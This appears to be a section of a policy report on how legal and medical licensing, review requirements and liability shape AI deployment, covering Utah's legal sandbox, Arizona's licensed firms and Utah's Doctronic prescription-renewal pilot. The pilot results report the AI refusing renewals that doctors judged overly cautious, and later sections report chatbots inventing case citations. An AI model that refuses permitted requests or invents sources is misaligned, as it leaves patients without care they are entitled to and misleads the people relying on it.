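How licensed professionals are paid affects how willingly they use AI, while licensing law controls whether anyone else may use it to serve the public. A company with a proven legal AI tool can sell it to lawyers anywhere in the United States, but in most states it risks a lawsuit or prosecution if it uses the tool to sell legal advice directly to the public.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

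Each state defines the practice of law for itself, through its highest court, a statute or both. The Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) contains the state's rules and a court working group's draft report on legal AI. In Utah, practising law means representing another person's interests by advising them or drafting documents in a way that applies the law to their circumstances. Only active members of the state bar may do this, and the restriction applies to companies as well as people. Violators face civil penalties, lawsuits from people they harm, and a criminal charge.

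State bars, attorneys general and courts share enforcement, and the mix varies by state. The Utah Supreme Court's working group says prosecutions are uncommon and cites research showing that lawyers report unlicensed practice more often than consumers do. This fits the view that licensing protects existing practitioners. Rarely enforced rules can still deter investors, because a successful company is more likely to attract a complaint.

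### Information and advice

Utah lets anyone publish legal forms and give general information about the law, but not specific advice about another person's situation. If a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit, for example, a website may explain the deadline for returning deposits and offer a blank letter. But if the website asks the tenant when she moved out, tells her that the landlord has missed the deadline and writes the letter for her, it is applying the law to her situation.

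A chatbot applies the law to a person's circumstances whenever someone describes a legal problem to it. Tax software does the same, and the working group thinks it would count as unauthorised practice in some places, although nobody proposes to shut it down.

Many companies rely on disclaimers. SixFifty, a legal software company that began with the law firm Wilson Sonsini, tells users that its service isn't legal advice and can make mistakes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) lists six providers whose terms describe their products as legal information or self-help, though the products in effect give advice. A disclaimer may not protect a company in court, because most states define the practice of law by what a service does.

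### Why a software company can't just hire lawyers

A second rule stops a software company from solving the problem by employing lawyers to check its AI's work. The ABA's Model Rule 5.4, which most states follow, bars lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers or practising in a firm that non-lawyers partly own. The Texas version prohibits non-lawyers from having any economic interest in a business that practises law, according to Austin Lawyer's *Bending the Rules*. A company may still employ lawyers to do its own legal work.

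Supporters of Rule 5.4 fear that outside owners would press lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) explains the critics' argument that the rule cuts law firms off from the money and technology that changed other industries. Removing only Rule 5.4 or only the ban on unauthorised practice would help an AI company only partly. Without Rule 5.4, the company could own a law firm but would still need lawyers to give advice. Without the ban, it could sell advice from software but could not share fees with lawyers who handled harder cases.

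### Lawsuits over legal software

In January 1999, a federal judge banned the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in wills and contracts. Within months the legislature amended the law to exempt software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban that June. The Utah working group describes the Texas exemption as recent and treats it as covering AI. But legislators wrote it for packaged software, and a court might read it more narrowly than the working group does.

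LegalZoom, which prepares documents from customers' answers to online questions, had to defend its service state by state. In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri ruled that it could sell blank forms, but that a jury could find its document preparation was unauthorised practice. LegalZoom settled, compensated customers and kept selling documents there. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court approved a settlement after a court-appointed referee found that a similar service was not unauthorised practice.

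In 2008, North Carolina's State Bar told LegalZoom to stop selling legal documents in the state. LegalZoom kept selling them throughout the dispute, but the State Bar refused to register the plans through which LegalZoom wanted to offer customers access to lawyers. In 2015, the US Supreme Court weakened the State Bar's position by ruling, in a case about the state's dentists, that licensing boards run by practitioners can face antitrust suits unless the state actively supervises them. The dispute ended that October with an agreement that LegalZoom could continue if a local lawyer reviewed its templates and it warned customers that the forms did not replace legal advice. The legislature passed a law with similar conditions in 2016.

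In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a deceptive-advertising case against DoNotPay, which had called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the service's limits and stop claiming without evidence that it performs like a lawyer. The FTC did not decide whether DoNotPay had practised law. An Illinois law firm sued DoNotPay for unauthorised practice, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of standing because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it.

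The first major case against a general chatbot is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Illinois in 2026. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Like most complaints about unlicensed practice, this one did not come from the person who received the advice. The Utah working group's draft, dated late August, mentions no ruling. If the insurer wins on that point, chatbots might have to stop answering many legal questions.

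### Utah's waivers

In August 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which organisations could apply for a waiver of the ownership rule, the unauthorised-practice rule or both. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that by January 2024 the court had received 105 applications and 51 organisations were authorised. They had provided 76,216 services and drawn 14 complaints. Nine of these alleged harm, such as a wrong legal result, which is one for every 8,468 services. The evaluation also gives a rate of one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, which would require 19 complaints rather than 14, so one of its figures must be wrong.

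By April 2025 there had been 20 complaints, or one for every 5,869 services, according to LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025).

Low complaint rates are weak evidence of quality, because clients often can't tell when legal work is bad and nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers. Three audits of authorised services found no substantial harm, but lawyers or their staff provided most of the services. People without a licence, or software acting in their place, provided only 13,932, about 18%, and always with some involvement from a lawyer. The figures are therefore almost no evidence of whether AI is safe working alone.

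Utah authorised one service designed to run with little or no involvement from lawyers, but it withdrew without ever launching. Three others combined software with lawyers, one each for contract review, personal injury and clearing criminal records. The record-clearing service has since left.

The trial began two years before ChatGPT, which is probably the main reason it did not lead to AI services. The working group dates AI's basic competence at complex legal tasks to 2025, and by then people were getting legal help directly from chatbots whose makers had never applied for a waiver. A forecaster who counted 2020 to 2025 as a delay caused by licensing would mistake the limits of the technology for an effect of the rules.

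The trial had other problems. Utah has about 1% of the US population, the waivers were temporary and other states had different rules, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *Legal Tech/AI and Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2025). The office had two full-time staff, and the court kept changing the requirements. After criticism from legislators and some lawyers, it restricted the trial to more innovative services aimed at underserved people in Utah. Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca report in *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2025) that the number of participants fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 in April 2025.

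### Permission with a disclaimer

The Utah working group now recommends a permanent exception in place of waivers. Any technology could provide legal services if it clearly notified users that it isn't a lawyer, that their conversations with it lack the confidentiality of talking to one, and that it can make mistakes. The working group has not decided whether to require a lawyer's involvement as well. That requirement would affect costs more than the notices would, since a lawyer who checks each answer adds to its price. The judges seemed open to an exception with disclaimers, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), but had not adopted one.

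Colorado has promised not to prosecute legal technology companies for three years if they tell users that they aren't lawyers, protect users' information, and have either a lawyer's supervision or some other check on quality. The promise excludes matters involving imprisonment, safety or child custody. New York's legislature is considering a bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal advice. A developer of two standalone tools, one for reporting bad housing conditions and one for recovering deposits, told the Utah working group that the bill could shut both down.

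### Arizona's licences

Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms in 2021 but kept its rules on unauthorised practice. Firms with non-lawyer owners need a licence from the state's Supreme Court. In 2024 the court refused no applications and granted 51 licences, which brought the number of active licences to 114, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025). Engstrom and colleagues counted 136 firms in April 2025, up from 19 in 2022. A year later, the state had approved more than 150 applications, according to The Washington Times (2026).

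Few of these firms were using advanced AI in 2025. All but two of the 136 employed lawyers to serve clients, as expected under the unauthorised-practice rules. About half planned to work at least partly on personal injury and similar cases, in which the lawyer takes a share of any money won. Outside investors can profit from those cases by advertising for more clients, without changing how lawyers do the work. AI companies have since begun to use the licences. In September 2025, for example, the legal AI company Eudia opened an Arizona firm to serve corporate clients.

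The evidence on harm conflicts. In 2024 the State Bar took disciplinary action against two firms and two of the lawyers responsible for firms' compliance, and the Stanford study found little sign of harm to consumers. But in February 2026 LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) described a newspaper investigation that found many complaints and weak oversight. The newspaper's reporter found more than a dozen licensees accused in court of breaking consumer protection rules, according to Arizona PBS's *Scrutiny grows over Arizona’s non-lawyer-owned law firms* (2026). The courts may not uphold these accusations, but a dozen out of about 150 licensees is a far higher share than the disciplinary record suggests. One proposed reform targeted call centres that advertise for clients but do no legal work, a problem that has little to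 do with AI.

In March 2026 Arizona tightened its rules, requiring licensed firms to provide legal services themselves instead of only referring clients elsewhere, and to do some of their business with people in Arizona (Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026)). That summer the state supreme court found that one applicant had too little connection to Arizona, although the court's committee had recommended approval (Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-98* (2026)). California, Florida, Maryland and Texas restrict their own lawyers from working with such firms, while Washington State has approved a pilot of its own. An Arizona licence therefore doesn't give an AI company access to the national market.

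### England and Wales

England and Wales reserve a short list of legal activities, such as conducting a lawsuit and appearing in court, for authorised people, but anyone may sell legal advice. Non-lawyers have been able to own law firms since about 2012, and roughly a tenth of firms now have such owners.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, its first firm built around AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, and charges as little as £2 for a letter to the debtor. It needed authorisation because it conducts lawsuits. The client must approve each step, named solicitors remain responsible, and the system may not suggest case law, since AI might invent it. The firm planned to check every output at first and only samples later.

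Garfield shows that a regulator can license a firm that delivers reserved work mainly through AI, and that a review requirement can shrink as evidence accumulates. One young firm is too little evidence to estimate a complaint rate or forecast how fast others will follow. Comparing England with similar American states would be a better test of how much the American rules slow the use of AI. If companies sold much more AI legal advice to the public in England, the American ban on unlicensed advice would be a likely reason.

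### People who act for themselves

Anyone in the United States may represent themselves in court, because the licensing rules only cover acting for another person. Self-representation is therefore one place to look for AI doing legal work that those rules don't block.

Zhang and colleagues counted federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. At least one party had no lawyer in 11.6% of them in fiscal 2022, 11.4% in 2023, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of cases with an unrepresented party rose 86% between 2022 and 2025, from 22,234 to 41,377, while the number in which every party had a lawyer rose 21%.

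They used the comparison with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts to separate this rise from changes that affected all cases. A new filing fee or a change in how clerks record cases should affect both groups. About nine in ten prisoners already acted without a lawyer, and prisoners generally have less access to chatbots. In simplified form, the estimate is

effect = (change in non-prisoner share) − (change in prisoner share)

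The non-prisoner share rose by 5.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, while the prisoner share fell slightly. Subtracting the prisoner change from the non-prisoner change, with districts weighted by size, gives an estimate of 6.6 points. The prisoner share was already falling by about 0.2 points a year before ChatGPT, and removing that trend lowers the estimate to 5.7 points.

The rise was largest in cases where the person suing has to write a complaint from scratch. These figures come from a separate set of court records and count only plaintiffs:

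| Type of case | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, 2010–2022 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other claims under statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social security appeals | 6.4% | 4.0% |

There was no rise in California's small claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. This pattern supports the idea that AI made drafting easier, but Zhang and colleagues did not observe whether anyone used AI. Most of the increase came in 2025, when the estimated effect was 6.6 points, compared with 1.5 in 2024. The comparison with prisoners can't rule out an event in 2025 that affected only people outside prison. It is also imperfect because the prisoners' share, near 90%, had little room to rise.

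The figures also do not show that AI replaced lawyers. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a person with a claim chooses between hiring a lawyer, acting alone and giving up. Suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 60% of the time, while acting alone takes $2,000 worth of effort and wins 40% of the time. Acting alone is then best for claims worth between $5,000 and $20,000. If AI cuts the effort to $500, that range widens to between $1,250 and $27,500. Without AI, people would have given up on the added claims below $5,000, and only the added claims above $20,000 would have gone to lawyers.

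The spending data suggest that most of the growth was at the bottom. In 2025, inflation-adjusted household spending on legal services was 12.1% above its earlier trend, though it had already risen above that trend in 2021, before ChatGPT. These national totals can't show what any particular litigant would have done without AI.

The study also did not measure how the cases ended. Zhang and colleagues mention other evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often, and the Utah working group notes that people representing themselves have filed papers citing cases that AI invented. Some of the growth in self-filed cases may therefore be work that AI did badly. More filings show that people are using the courts more, but a forecaster would need outcomes for similar claims to know whether AI did the work to a professional standard.

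### What a licence stops

Rinehart's distinction between reserving an activity and reserving a decision matters because most legal work takes place outside court, and people and companies do much of it for themselves. Utah's rules expressly permit employees to handle legal matters in their company's internal business. The company with the forty-page supply contract could let its purchasing staff review it with AI, without involving a lawyer.

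| Work | Does the licence stop AI doing it without a lawyer? |
|---|---|
| Drafting one's own will, letter or court papers | No, though the chatbot's maker may face a claim for giving advice |
| Reviewing a company's own contracts | No |
| Drafting inside a law firm | No, but a lawyer answers for the result |
| Selling individual advice to the public | Usually, unless the state has an exception |
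| Filing papers or appearing in court for someone else | Yes, with narrow exceptions |

As in accounting, a single licensing delay does not fit all of these. Self-filed federal cases had nearly doubled by 2025 without any change in the law, but a forecaster who applies a single delay will predict that the public's use of AI for legal work stays near zero until the law changes.

For the first three kinds of work, a forecaster should add no delay for licensing. For advice sold to the public, past disputes suggest a wide range of delays. Texas legalised software within six months of a court banning it, North Carolina took seven years to settle with LegalZoom, and Utah still has no permanent rule six years after it began its trial programme. Permission will also come one state at a time, so a company might sell AI advice in Texas for years before it can do so in New York. Permission to represent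 other people in court will probably take longest, since courts control who appears before them and none of these American reforms lets software do it.

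## Who may practise medicine

Medical software often needs two separate permissions. The FDA decides whether a company may sell the product as a medical device, and each state decides who may diagnose, prescribe and treat. By contrast, a company that sells legal advice from software mainly has to deal with the rules on who may practise law.

### Clearance and licence

The FDA reviews a device for a particular use, such as marking suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from this review, if the clinician can independently check the basis for the advice. Clearance allows a company to sell its product but does not license the product to practise medicine. The AI eye examination for people with diabetes raises few licensing problems because a licensed clinician orders it and decides on any treatment.

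Federal law allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and the states do the licensing. An AI system that prescribes needs a state to license it or waive the requirement, and the FDA may also decide that it is a medical device. When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah could waive only its own rules, so the company behind the system still has to follow federal law.

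FDA clearance does not let software work alone where state law reserves the task for licensed professionals, so a forecaster who assumes it does will predict deployment too early. Some tools can be used without clearance because the FDA exempts them or chooses not to act against them, so a forecast of their use need not wait for clearance.

### Laws that require a clinician

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). Many of the new laws require a human somewhere in the process, but the requirements differ widely. The table includes one bill and one draft to show where legislators may go next.

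| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 | A licensed clinician must make any insurance denial based on medical need |
| Texas SB 815 | In force since September 2025 | No automated system may make an insurance denial, even in part |
| Washington SB 5395 | Passed in 2026 | A physician must review any denial that an algorithm proposes |
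| Illinois HB 1806 | In force since August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may help with support tasks |
| Rhode Island S 2197 | Passed in 2026 | AI may support mental health care but not replace therapy |
| Illinois SB 3702 | Bill | AI may not do nursing assessments, care plans or triage |
| Utah clinical AI law | Draft for the 2027 session | AI may act without a clinician's review only under a temporary state agreement |

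The descriptions of the Washington and Rhode Island laws and the Illinois nursing bill come from Khan's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (2026).

Insurance has attracted the most activity, including laws on human involvement in seven states, which Rinehart counted but did not name. Most such laws restrict denials and let insurers approve requests automatically. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests for treatment and would approve 85,000 of them. If AI handles the approvals alone and doctors read the other 15,000, doctors keep only about 15% of the reviewing work. The insurer also has a new reason to approve cheap treatments, because if each doctor's review costs $40, denying a $30 test costs more than paying for it.

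The Texas law is stricter because it bars AI from contributing to a denial, although insurers may use AI for administrative support and fraud detection.

Therapy laws preserve much more human work. The Illinois law bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, but allows AI to help with notes, scheduling and billing. If a therapist spends 50 minutes with a client and 10 minutes on paperwork, AI can remove at most a sixth of the hour. The law exempts peer support and self-help materials, so it may not cover a chatbot that people confide in if the company does not offer the chatbot as therapy.

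### What counts as a review

Many laws require only that a person review the AI's output, and how much labour this preserves depends on how thorough the review must be. Khan lists wording that ranges from "involvement" to "meaningful review". Under some laws, a quick look is enough to avoid other duties. California, for example, requires clinics to tell patients when AI wrote a message about their care, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

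Utah's draft law, published on 24 November 2026, defines the term more strictly. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed provider must evaluate each output for each patient before it reaches them, and must be able to change or reject it. Five common shortcuts do not count:

- reading only some of the outputs
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received
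- making sure only that the software worked or that the paperwork is filled in
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information

The last of these matters most for labour costs. A hospital could not meet the requirement by asking one doctor to approve hundreds of outputs an hour, so better AI would reduce reviewing time only if its work were also easier to check. The draft would also stop hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment, which could slow deployment even of tools they have already bought.

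### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has also gone further than any other state in letting AI act alone. In January 2026 it announced the first state-approved programme in which an AI system takes part in deciding prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, which offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors.

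Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The state did not license the software. A prescription can therefore carry a licensed person's name even if no licensed person has read it, which probably helps with the federal rule on who may prescribe.

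The programme covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It excludes controlled substances and injections. Most of the drugs are routine, but the list includes some for which a mistake could be serious: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat.

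A patient proves their identity through an outside company and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic compares the prescription with the records of Surescripts, a national prescription network, and passes the case to a doctor if a newer prescription has a different dose. The AI then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It refers complicated or worrying cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

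The agreement reduces the doctors' role in steps. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. At three minutes per review, checking all of 10,000 monthly renewals would take doctors 500 hours, and checking only the sample would take 25 to 50. Under the definition in Utah's draft law, only the first step counts as meaningful review.

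### What the trial found

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's refusals and called the other 31% overly cautious.

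For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| The AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Do not renew | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Do not renew | Doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

The AI was therefore about four times as likely to refuse a renewal that a doctor would have allowed as to recommend one that neither doctor supported. Doctronic could adjust the system to approve more renewals, but it would probably then approve more doubtful ones too.

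The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The sample was also small. If the trial had handled 250 requests, the 3% of recommendations that neither doctor supported would be about five cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. The results also lack a comparison with ordinary practice. In most disputed cases the second doctor disagreed with the first, so some of the disagreement reflects differences between doctors.

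About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The absence of incidents is weak evidence about rare harms. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two steps were seriously harmed, the true rate could be as high as one in 400. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without an incident.

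### Opposition and slow progress

The trial has moved more slowly than Doctronic expected. In July 2026 the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*), but in November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, according to Tanner.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news and called for the state to suspend it, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, making the related point that a patient's laboratory results may call for a change in the drug. The state kept the trial going and set up a working group with the board. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether Doctronic should have to see each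 patient's medical record. This requirement would give the AI more of the information a regular doctor has, but make the service harder to run for patients whose records are spread across several clinics.

Utah has since extended the idea to first prescriptions. In October it approved trials for acne treatments, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). First prescriptions are a harder test than renewals, because no clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug.

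These permissions are temporary. Nolla's lasts 12 months from the service's launch, and the draft law would keep AI that acts without review under temporary agreements. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have similar programmes, but the law firm Hooper Lundy says it remains unsettled who oversees clinical AI there. In December 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, called for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses or renews prescriptions (Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The federation can only recommend rules, and each state decides whether to adopt them.

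### Federal proposals

Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. It would let AI count as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, provided it had state authorisation and FDA clearance or approval. The bill would therefore remove the federal obstacle but leave the decision to each state. Congress has not passed it.

Senator Bill Cassidy's PATIENT AI Act, a discussion draft from October 2026, would set up a Medicare trial of payments for clinical AI that works without a clinician, according to Nonalgorithmic. If it passed, Medicare could pay companies for a service that most states still reserve for licensed people.

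The federal government is also funding the technology through its health research agency, ARPA-H, which has a programme to build AI agents that manage heart disease. If the programme produces a system that passes its tests, state licensing will become a more obvious obstacle.

### When states freed nurses from supervision

No state has let AI prescribe without supervision for long enough to measure the effects. The closest evidence comes from nurses, who in many states now do work independently that once required a doctor's supervision. Fooken and colleagues treat review requirements for AI as a new form of that supervision.

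Nurse practitioners have graduate training and can diagnose patients and prescribe. Some states have relaxed their rules on supervising nurse practitioners, in different years, so economists can subtract the change in outcomes in states that kept the rules from the change in states that relaxed them. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison between prisoners' and other court cases. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

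Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, used insurance claims to show that stricter rules on nurse practitioners raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3% to 16%. They found no evidence that the rules affected infant deaths or malpractice premiums, though both are crude measures of a checkup's quality.

Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse Practitioner Independence, Health Care Utilization, and Health Outcomes*, found that letting nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision led to more routine checkups and fewer emergency visits for conditions that ordinary care can manage. They attribute this partly to lower administrative costs, since doctors may charge for the written agreements that supervision often involves. Smith (2022), however, found no evidence that the number of patients seen changed. The evidence for lower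 prices and better access is therefore stronger than the evidence that practices treat more people.

Unsupervised practice has also been studied in anaesthesia, where the stakes are higher. In 2001 Medicare began letting states opt out of its requirement that a doctor supervise nurse anaesthetists, and 14 states had done so by 2005. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians*, analysed Medicare records from 1999 to 2005 and found no evidence that opting out increased deaths or complications in hospital. The nurse anaesthetists' professional association funded the study. Deaths from anaesthesia are also so rare that a small increase would be hard to detect.

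### Licensing in the pandemic

The fastest change in medical licensing came in 2020, when states let doctors treat patients across state lines by video or telephone. Medicare patients' remote visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020.

The licensing waivers explain little of the rise in remote visits. Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues (2022) found that, among Medicare patients who had a remote visit in the first half of 2021, only about 5% had one with a clinician in another state. More than half of the out-of-state visits involved patients who lived within 15 miles of a state border. Medicare had also started paying for remote visits with patients at home, and people wanted to avoid infection. A forecaster who credits the whole increase to the waivers would greatly overestimate the effect of changing licensing law alone.

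The waivers show that states can suspend licensing rules within weeks in an emergency. Most states later let the waivers expire, so a rapid change may not last.

### How far the nursing evidence applies to software

The findings on prices probably underestimate the effect for software. Training a nurse practitioner takes years, so ending their supervision does not immediately add more of them, whereas a company can serve another thousand patients with the same software at little extra cost. Supervision of nurses was also often light. Some states required a doctor to check only a sample of a nurse's charts, which Utah's draft would not accept as meaningful review of AI. Removing a requirement to read every output would save much more labour.

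The safety findings are much less useful. Nurses had passed examinations and often worked under supervision for years before a state let them practise independently, and a board can suspend a nurse who makes dangerous mistakes. Nurses' errors are also largely independent of one another, while a faulty software update could affect every patient on the same day. But a company can also correct a fault everywhere at once, and doctors can audit every decision the software makes. Trials of the software itself are better evidence of its safety than studies of nurses.

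The evidence from nursing is most useful for estimating how quickly the law changes. The first nurse practitioners trained in Colorado in 1965, and sixty years later only a little over half of the states let them practise independently. The first states to change did so decades before the most recent. AI may spread faster because it is cheaper and the shortage of doctors is severe, but forecasters should still expect some states to resist for decades. Licensing should add almost no delay for software that helps clinicians with work they sign. AI that prescribes alone could be allowed as early as 2027 in Utah, but not until after 2050 in the most reluctant states.

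### Asking a chatbot

Patients don't need a state's permission to describe their symptoms to a general chatbot. In a 2024 survey by the health research organisation KFF, about one in six American adults said they used AI chatbots at least monthly for health information. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. That total includes questions about diet and exercise, and OpenAI has an incentive to report a large number, but even a tenth of it would be 23 million people.

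Asking chatbots medical questions is a widespread use of AI, but it counts only partly as deployment, because much of it leaves paid work unchanged. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a symptom. Of these, 60 would otherwise have searched the web, 25 see a doctor anyway, 10 skip a visit they would have made, and 5 make a visit they would not have made. The chatbot has answered 100 medical questions, but paid visits fall by only 5. Health records and insurance claims would show the change in visits but not its cause.

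Some of these conversations meet needs that doctors were not meeting. OpenAI said that about seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours. A person who learns at midnight that a rash can wait until morning benefits even if no bill changes.

AI that does well in tests may still not help patients. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2025) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods. Participants often left out important details or misread the advice. The study used older models, and newer systems that ask better questions may narrow the gap.

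A chatbot also cannot order a blood test, write a prescription or get an insurer to pay, so its user often still needs a clinician for the next step, even if its advice is correct. A forecaster who counts health conversations as replaced medical visits will therefore predict a fall in doctors' work that does not appear in billing records.

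## Liability and insurance

Even where the law lets AI do a task, a professional may refuse to rely on it for fear of a lawsuit. How long that fear delays deployment depends on whom an injured person can sue, how courts judge someone who followed or ignored the software, and who pays the award.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and so injured her. Courts judge breach by comparing the doctor's conduct with the standard of care. American courts traditionally based that standard on custom, meaning what other doctors normally do. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Under a strict custom rule, a doctor who uses a better tool than her colleagues takes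 a legal risk until they use it too. Under the newer rule, a good published trial of the tool could protect the doctor sooner.

A patient harmed after a doctor relied on AI can sue the doctor for malpractice, the hospital as the doctor's employer, or the software's maker for selling a defective product. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) warns that AI makes these claims harder to tell apart. Doctors may be liable for trusting a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool that was available.

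The doctor or hospital is usually easier to sue than the software maker. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving a defect in complex software is expensive, so patients have a reason to sue the doctor even when the software was at fault. European law also defines a defect as a lack of safety, and a court might decide that a program that misses a tumour performs badly but is not unsafe. Courts in 25 European countries heard only 547 product liability cases of any kind between 2000 and 2016. Such claims are much more common in the United States.

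Makers also limit their liability by contract. Amir and colleagues argue that a start-up could serve thousands of people with faulty legal software and owe them far more than it owns. Some people are suing large developers directly. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, a case about health advice, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers "faded" with prolonged use, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

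Clients can sue lawyers for malpractice in much the same way. An audit firm may face claims from the company it audited and from investors who relied on the accounts, and its regulator can also penalise it.

### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts can also punish lawyers directly. In federal court, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law it cites. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but punished the lawyers for not checking its output and for standing by the cases when challenged.

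Penalties have since become harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, because she thought fines were not deterring others. By late 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide involving invented material. That is few compared with the roughly 250,000 civil cases in American federal courts in a single year, excluding prisoners' cases, though some invented citations must have gone unnoticed.

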